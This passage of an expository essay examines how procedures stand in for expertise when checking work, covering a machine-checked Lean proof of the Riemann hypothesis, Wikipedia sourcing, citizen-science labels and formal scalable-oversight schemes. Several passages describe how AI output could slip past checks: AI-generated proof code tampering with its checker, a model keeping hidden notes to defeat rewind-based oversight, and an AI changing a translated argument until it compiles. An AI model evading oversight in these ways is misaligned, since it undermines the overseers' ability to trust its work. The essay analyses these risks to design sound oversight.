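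Nanoda took about 28 minutes, and con-leche just over three. A beginner might have misread some of the results. Lean4lean stopped on five modules because it reached its step limit, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict on the proof because they could not handle one kind of definition in it. Sutherland recorded this as different from a rejection, and a newer con-leche accepted the proof.

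Some of the slowest checks were still running after the announcement. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, the official kernel was still checking the full exported proof, though it had already accepted every module in a different check. Buzzard was waiting for the complete comparator run.

### Why the checkers used an inert export

Building a Lean project runs its author's code, which could delete files or tamper with the program that is supposed to check the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. But an overseer who relied on that would be trusting the author again.

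The recommended method is to build the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and then export the finished proof as plain data. The export of Alpöge's proof is a file of about 62 gigabytes that lists definitions and proof steps. The checkers read this file without running any of the author's code, so hidden instructions cannot interfere. A sandboxed build and an ordinary one produced identical exports, so it is very unlikely that the code tampered with the ordinary one.

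Requiring a machine-checked proof is like requiring a student to quote the source paragraph behind a sentence in a Wikipedia article. In both cases, others can inspect what the author provides without trusting his account of how he produced it.

### Where the experts were

Once the tools existed, a person who knew no number theory could have run the checks. Following Sutherland's instructions takes a few commands and about 100 gigabytes of memory. No specialist had to follow Alpöge's argument before the communities accepted his theorem.

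But specialists had already written and vetted Mathlib's definitions, and others had designed Lean's logic and its checkers. Specialists could also recognize that a timeout in a checker was not a rejection of the proof. Most of this work came before the proof and will serve for many others, so each proof needs much less expert work than a traditional review. The check also doesn't depend on whether experts like the author or how tired they are by page 200,000.

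Checking the definitions is likely to remain the bottleneck. When a theorem isn't stated in Mathlib, the community's guide still requires a Lean expert to confirm that the code means what its author claims. The Next Web reports that Mathlib had about 3,000 proposed additions waiting, that it does not accept reviews by AI, and that its volunteers are reluctant to read AI-generated code because most of it is poor. If AI writes definitions faster than people can vet them, we should expect more machine-checked proofs of theorems whose meaning is uncertain.

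### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Two days after the announcement, according to Maier, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end. The certificate lets people use the theorem anyway. Volunteers combined it with an existing formal proof to establish Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers, and comparator accepted the result. The results in the many papers that assume the Riemann hypothesis no longer need that assumption.

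Mathematicians also read proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere, which a list of valid steps may not reveal. People still have to judge what is interesting. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician quoted in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, notes that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting.

Explanations of the proof began to appear almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (nasqret, 2026) divides the argument into 14 components and locates the main difficulty in a single estimate about sums over primes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. Its 22 November version still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. The Lean proof does not have these gaps.

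A certificate for the code doesn't cover a written explanation of it, either. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. The paper found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match OpenAI's written proof. A student could therefore learn a faulty argument from a paper whose theorem Lean has correctly certified. Alpöge's proof avoided this problem when he released it, because the code was the only complete version he published.

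Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the Lean code, and on 25 November they released a compact edition that proves all five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Another edition, of about 300,000 lines, is easier to read. Rubinstein ran the complete comparator check on the compact edition. After five hours all six kernels had accepted it, and the theorems matched the challenge exactly, so there was no longer any reason to wait for the slow checks of the original. The compact edition is still long, but a team of mathematicians could realistically work through it.

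### Proofs about software

Programs follow exact rules, so people can prove things about them in the same way. Langley (2026) observes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, only whether a proof exists matters in theory, and this makes the work very suitable for AI. Such proofs used to take a prohibitive amount of work. The engineers behind seL4, a verified core for operating systems, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program.

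Some verified programs are already in everyday use. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a library that adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy. The library has more than 12,000 lines of proof, and Amazon's cloud division uses it in one of its services.

The results are impressive where the proofs apply. In early 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original, for files under a gigabyte. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, stressed that the proof covered every possible input. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a Claude agent attack the program with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found a way to crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified, and a more serious fault in the software that runs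 all Lean programs.

Writing a complete specification, the software equivalent of the right theorem, is harder than it seems. The theorem about restoring the original file also holds for a program that leaves every file unchanged and so compresses nothing. Someone has to add that the output follows the standard format, that typical files get smaller and that the program finishes in reasonable time. The kernel cannot distinguish an accidental omission from a deliberate one.

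A specification can also be wrong. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), by the security firm Symbolic Software, describes two errors in the formal specification of an encryption library made by Cryspen, with which Symbolic Software is in open dispute. One was a wrong rounding constant, apparently copied from the function above, which in one setting gave 832 instead of 0 for an input of 0. The program itself was correct, so checking the proof that it met the specification would have revealed the mismatch, but by default the software accepted that proof without checking it. If the program had contained the same wrong constant, even a complete proof would have passed.

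The Riemann hypothesis suits machine checking unusually well because mathematicians have long agreed on exactly what it says. The man with back pain has a question that is much harder to state. Someone could write a formal argument that derives an estimate for him from the 2024 review's figures for opioid dependence, and the kernel could check the derivation. But it could not check whether the studies diagnosed dependence correctly, or whether their patients were like him. Those claims would have to be axioms and would appear in the list of assumptions, so he would at least know what to ask his doctor.

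## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all nine cases, people or programs accept or reject work by checking something easier to judge than its truth, such as a footnote, a vote or a logical step. What they check largely determines which errors get through.

| Case | What people or programs check | Errors they catch | Errors they miss | Where expertise enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
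| Wikipedia's sourcing rule | Whether a reliable source contains the claim | Claims without a source | Mistakes in the sources, contradictions between articles | Authors of the sources, editors who weigh conflicting views |
| False claims on Wikipedia | New edits and articles, mostly at a glance | Most hoax articles, within a day | Small isolated errors, sources few can read, slanted selection | People who read the language or know the history |
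| AI-written Wikipedia articles | Style, then whether the sources contain the claims | Fabricated references, failed verification | Faults in unflagged articles, AI-written sources | Course instructors, journalists who list fake news sites |
| Volunteers' image labels | Agreement between volunteers | Scattered individual mistakes | Mistakes that most volunteers share | The species list, reference labels, tests for bias |
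| Wildlife records | Whether a record is unusual, or a second person agrees | Species out of place or season | Look-alikes that are both common locally | Local filters, reviewers of flagged records |
| AI answers with citations | Whether the source exists and supports the claim | Fabricated references, many unsupported claims | Wrong sources, one-sided selection | The choice of trusted sources, the weighing of evidence |
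| AI answers with flags | The system's stated doubt | Errors made with low confidence | Errors made with high confidence | Answers to test questions, the choice of threshold |
| Judges without the knowledge | An adviser's consistency, or two debaters' quotations | Contradictions, evidence an opponent can quote | Wrong conclusions built from true details | The opponent |
| Machine-checked proof | Every logical step, and a match with an agreed statement | Invalid steps, hidden assumptions | A statement that is too weak | Definitions, the logic, the checking programs |

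### What a passed check means

Passing the check comes close to guaranteeing truth only in the last case. If the checking programs work properly and Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, a proof that passes means the hypothesis is true. The other checks test something that usually goes with truth. The connection is strong for photographs of zebras, since the animal is in the picture and most people recognise it. It is weaker for a Wikipedia article, which can match its source exactly and repeat the source's mistake. eBird's filter accepts a report of a common bird in its usual season even if nobody looked for the bird.

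A claim that fails a check can also be true, as when a correct proof lacks one step or a true sentence has the wrong footnote. Because the writer has not supplied the evidence, a reviewer has good reason to send the work back, but little reason to conclude that the claim is false.

### Whether checkers make the same mistakes

A second checker helps only if it catches some of the errors that the first one misses, so a different kind of checker often helps more than another of the same kind. Museum visitors and an AI model were each wrong about more than a fifth of the British wildlife photographs, but they were almost always right when they agreed. The kernel nanoda, which was written separately, caught several mistakes that Lean's own kernel missed, while lean4lean, which was partly copied from Lean's kernel, shared one of that kernel's bugs.

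Checkers can also lose their independence over time, as when iNaturalist's users and its AI learn names from each other. To detect this, somebody has to test the checkers on items with known answers and count how often they get the same items wrong.

### Whether the producer adapts

Gazelles don't change their markings to fool volunteers, so the volunteers' accuracy should stay about the same from year to year if the photographs are similar. Hoaxers do adapt. The program that recognised hoaxes on Wikipedia relied partly on how long an article's creator had been registered, but a hoaxer who learns this can register early and wait.

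An AI system can adapt without intending to deceive, as when training on raters' preferences favours convincing quotations over representative ones. Error rates measured before the training may then be too optimistic.

An overseer can make a check so strict that knowing how it works doesn't help an AI cheat. Lean's rules are public, but the only way to get a false theorem past them is to find a bug. An overseer can also make the check unpredictable by waiting until the work is finished and then choosing at random what to inspect.

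### Whether checking costs less than producing

Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. The proof checker Nanoda took 28 minutes to check a proof whose prose version ran past 250,000 pages. Checking a Wikipedia article also used to take editors less work than writing it by hand took its author, but Wiki Education found that cleaning up AI-written articles took far longer than the students had spent on them.

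Even a quick check has to be someone's job. Looking up a cited paper takes about a minute, yet about one in 277 biomedical papers indexed in PubMed in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. A program can do the searching. The one used for these figures checked 126 million references with a precision of 91%, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. About one in 11 of the references it flagged as fabricated was therefore a false alarm, so a journal that used it would have to let authors reply.

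### How many passed checks are enough

In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues worked out when passing checks justifies accepting an AI's claim. They require every check to have a known limit on how often it passes a false claim.

Let *q* be this limit, which assumes that the reviewer carries out the check correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that he does. A false claim then fails the check with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*), so it passes with probability at most *b* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The reviewer starts with a score of 1 and raises it by dividing by *b* each time the claim passes a check. He accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest rate of false acceptance he will tolerate. For a δ of 5%, the score must reach 20. He rejects the claim if it fails a check or if he runs out of time before the score reaches 1/δ.

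The first guarantee limits the probability of accepting a false claim, P(accept | claim is false), to at most δ. This holds whatever the AI answers, even if it adapts its answers to earlier questions. A false claim passes each check with a probability of at most *b*. Passing divides the score by *b* and failing sets it to zero, so the score does not rise on average. Because the score also starts at 1 and never goes below zero, it has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

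The second guarantee limits false alarms. Let *a* be the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer to a question, and *n* the number of passed checks needed to reach the threshold. If *a* and *c* are the same in every round and the reviewer has time for *n* checks, P(accept | claim is true) ≥ (*ac*)ⁿ. To guarantee that he rejects at most a share γ of true claims, he needs (*ac*)ⁿ ≥ 1 − γ.

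Suppose a conference schedule must meet 20 requirements and violates exactly one of them. The organiser draws a requirement at random for each check, and may draw the same one again. If he never makes a mistake, a single check misses the violation 95% of the time. The bad schedule has a 5.1% chance of passing 58 checks and a 4.8% chance of passing 59. If he overlooks the violation in 10% of the checks that land on it, the chance *b* that a single check misses it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.955, and he needs 66 checks to bring the schedule's chance of passing below 5%.

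Now suppose that in 1% of his checks he also sees a conflict that isn't there. A flawless schedule has a 0.99⁶⁶, or about 52%, chance of surviving 66 checks, so he rejects nearly half of the good schedules. To accept at least 80% of them, he could make no more than 22 checks, so no number of checks meets both targets. Zhang and colleagues use the single figure *c* for both kinds of mistake, which is even harsher. With *c* at 0.9, their second guarantee ensures only that he accepts about one flawless schedule in a thousand.

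With only 20 requirements, the organiser would do better to check the whole list. If he does so twice, and his mistakes are independent, he misses the violation about 1% of the time and accepts 67% of flawless schedules. Random checks save work only when a bad schedule violates many of its requirements. In Zhang and colleagues' example, which has 100 requirements, he needs 332 random checks. If he draws only one check in five at random and uses the rest to follow up his suspicions, he needs 1,663 checks in total, because the chance that a follow-up question exposes a fault is unknown, so those questions add nothing to the guarantee.

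Some checks are much stronger. To test whether an AI has multiplied two large grids of numbers correctly, a reviewer can multiply the original grids and the AI's answer by the same random column of zeros and ones, and compare the results. A wrong answer fails this test at least half the time, wherever the error is. With the error rates Zhang and colleagues assume for the reviewer and the AI, five such tests accept at most about 3% of wrong answers and at least 91% of correct ones.

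*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) studies conclusions that a few mistakes cannot change. Suppose an AI reaches a verdict from a million small judgements, and the verdict would stay the same even if any 2% of them changed. If the verdict is wrong although the AI combined the judgements correctly, more than 2% of the judgements must be wrong. A random sample of 150 would then include at least one wrong judgement more than 95% of the time. A separate part of the method checks that the AI combined the judgements correctly.

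The method also prevents the AI from fitting its answers to earlier questions. The overseer saves the model's state, asks a question, and restores that state before asking the next one, so the model has no record of the earlier question. This fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't restore. In a small test with a program that recognises handwritten digits, the overseer looked up about 76 answers, even for a computation that used 67 million. Somebody still has to know the right answers to the sampled questions. A single error can also change many conclusions, just as one conflict can spoil a schedule.

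### Why source checks have no known limit

Random checks of an answer's references can give a guarantee only about those references. But the man with back pain wants to know whether the answer itself is right, and Zhang and colleagues stress that checking a source does not show whether the source is correct.

Suppose every reference in a medical answer exists and contains what the answer attributes to it, but the answer leaves out a large review that contradicts them all. The answer passes every source check, so *q* is 1, and *b* is also 1 however careful the reader is. Dividing the score by 1 doesn't change it, so even a thousand passed checks bring the reader no closer to the threshold. Of the four questions about a source, whether it exists and whether it contains the claim can have a known limit. The other two, whether it is right and whether the writer chose it fairly, can have one only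 if someone can list everything that would make the answer wrong.

Average accuracy in past tests is no substitute, because it can hide a kind of error that the checker nearly always misses. The average helps in choosing between two chatbots, but it doesn't limit the chance that a particular answer is wrong, especially if training has steered the chatbot towards errors the checker misses.

Free questioning has no known limit either. In simulations that Zhang and colleagues report, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the more capable Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to science problems. Haiku accepted 67% of the right first answers and only 15% of the wrong ones, counting cases where Sonnet kept its answer. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku may have known too little about the harder subjects to ask useful questions. A layman questioning a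 chatbot about pharmacology may well be in the same position, though these simulations used models rather than people.

### Replacing, moving or sorting

None of the nine cases shows procedure replacing expertise entirely. The Riemann proof comes closest, because anyone with a large enough computer can run the check, but specialists wrote the definitions and designed the logic. Some checks, such as searching for a cited title or noticing that two articles give different dates, need almost no expertise at any stage. They establish that a paper exists or that one of the two dates is wrong, but not which claims are true.

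Where no fixed check exists, adding a person may not help. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI. Most of these experiments let people use their own judgement, so they are better evidence about overseers without a procedure than about procedures.

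The evidence that expertise has moved elsewhere is much better. Ecologists compiled the list of species for the Serengeti volunteers, local birdwatchers wrote eBird's filters, and textbook writers supplied most of what Wikipedia's editors know. The procedures also did worse where this expertise was missing. Volunteers could not label a duiker because it was not on the list, and invented Russian battles stayed on Chinese Wikipedia for years because few of its editors could read the footnotes.

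Moving expertise to an earlier stage saves a lot of work if the same question keeps coming up. One definition of the zeta function can be used in every later proof about it, and one filter can be used for every birdwatcher in a county. Moving expertise earlier saves much less work when each question is different. For example, no specialist could have decided in advance how the evidence on opioids applies to one man's back, dose and medical history.

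Procedure can also identify which work is more likely to be wrong, though how well it does so varies greatly. Serengeti labels on which volunteers disagreed were wrong about 75 times as often as the others. iNaturalist's unconfirmed records were wrong about seven times as often as its Research Grade ones. In the most successful debates between AI systems, judges' less confident verdicts were wrong about four times as often as their confident ones. For each comparison, someone had to find the right answers for both the accepted and the doubtful items. Nobody has done this for the Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education's detector left unflagged. Procedure can also miss errors. For example, nothing about the mislabelled flycatchers would have triggered eBird's filter.

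Sorting works only if the doubtful cases reach an expert. A layman may not send them on, because an AI's answer can make him feel that he knows enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. In one experiment, 310 Americans, some of whom could consult an AI, could answer or decline to answer six questions. This finding favours fixed rules about when to ask an expert, such as eBird's filters.

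### When checking becomes a ritual

A procedure can also lose its value when people work mainly to pass it. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that auditing can become a ritual that reassures people whether or not the work is good. From the early 1980s, audits in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, which Power attributes more to political demands than to evidence that the audits worked. An auditor who cannot judge surgery or teaching can still examine an organisation's records and internal controls. The organisation then has a reason to produce records that are easy to audit, which can take time away from surgery or teaching.

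Demanding a source for every claim could have the same effect on AI. If developers reward a system for putting a link after every sentence, it will do so, and readers may trust the answer more without opening any of the links. The successful hoaxes on Wikipedia had more footnotes than the failed ones.

Power arguably groups together very different activities. He says that the definition of an audit matters less to him than how the idea spreads, but an auditor who finds money missing from a bank account has discovered more than one who finds a form missing from a teacher's file. His argument therefore shows how audits can go wrong better than how often they do. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power 2024) answers some of his critics with a model of how the audit trail shapes an organisation over time. The danger in auditing is greatest where work can pass without being good, and smaller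 in Lean, where a proof written only to satisfy the kernel is still a proof.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) finds a similar problem in audits of software that interprets DNA evidence. An audit can arguably comply with the official standard without achieving its intended purpose. The paper uses the term "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility to an inadequate system. It also cites studies of New York City's law on AI hiring tools, under which an audit might comply without fully assessing bias.

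### Auditing whether people understand the work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it to test whether they understand it. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates for an international standard on managing AI, but that standard covers whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand what they are building.

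The audit resembles the oral examination of a thesis. The team gets short notice, so it has little time to cram, and the meeting might last 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one person must show thorough understanding of each important part of the design, the code and the research process. Nobody has to explain model behavior that the whole field doesn't understand. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures can lead the company to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals should face no punishment, since fear would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

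These rules address some of Power's concerns, because an unrehearsed answer is harder to fake than a document. But no company has tried such an audit, and auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it. A team can also understand its work thoroughly and still be wrong. The auditors need to know as much as specialists in the field, so the proposal requires more expertise rather than substituting for it.

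Defenders of procedure can reply that experts also make mistakes and cannot read everything. Single experts mislabelled about 3% of the Serengeti photographs, and in the medical literature specialists misquote their sources in about one statement in six. The volume of AI work makes it even harder for experts to read everything. The same proposal examined open-source AI projects and found that regular contributors' median output of code rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on code with signs of AI use as they had written on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other code. Fewer comments do not prove that people understand less, but the proposal also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

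Expertise may also become scarcer if people learn less when AI does the work. The proposal cites randomised experiments in which software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were not much faster on average.

Comprehension audits deal with the volume by sampling. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5% of it, the same chance requires 90 audits. Sampling can reveal a general loss of understanding, but it provides little evidence about any particular piece of work that the auditors did not choose. A company that audited 17 of the 1,000 pieces of research it produced in a quarter would leave 983 unexamined.
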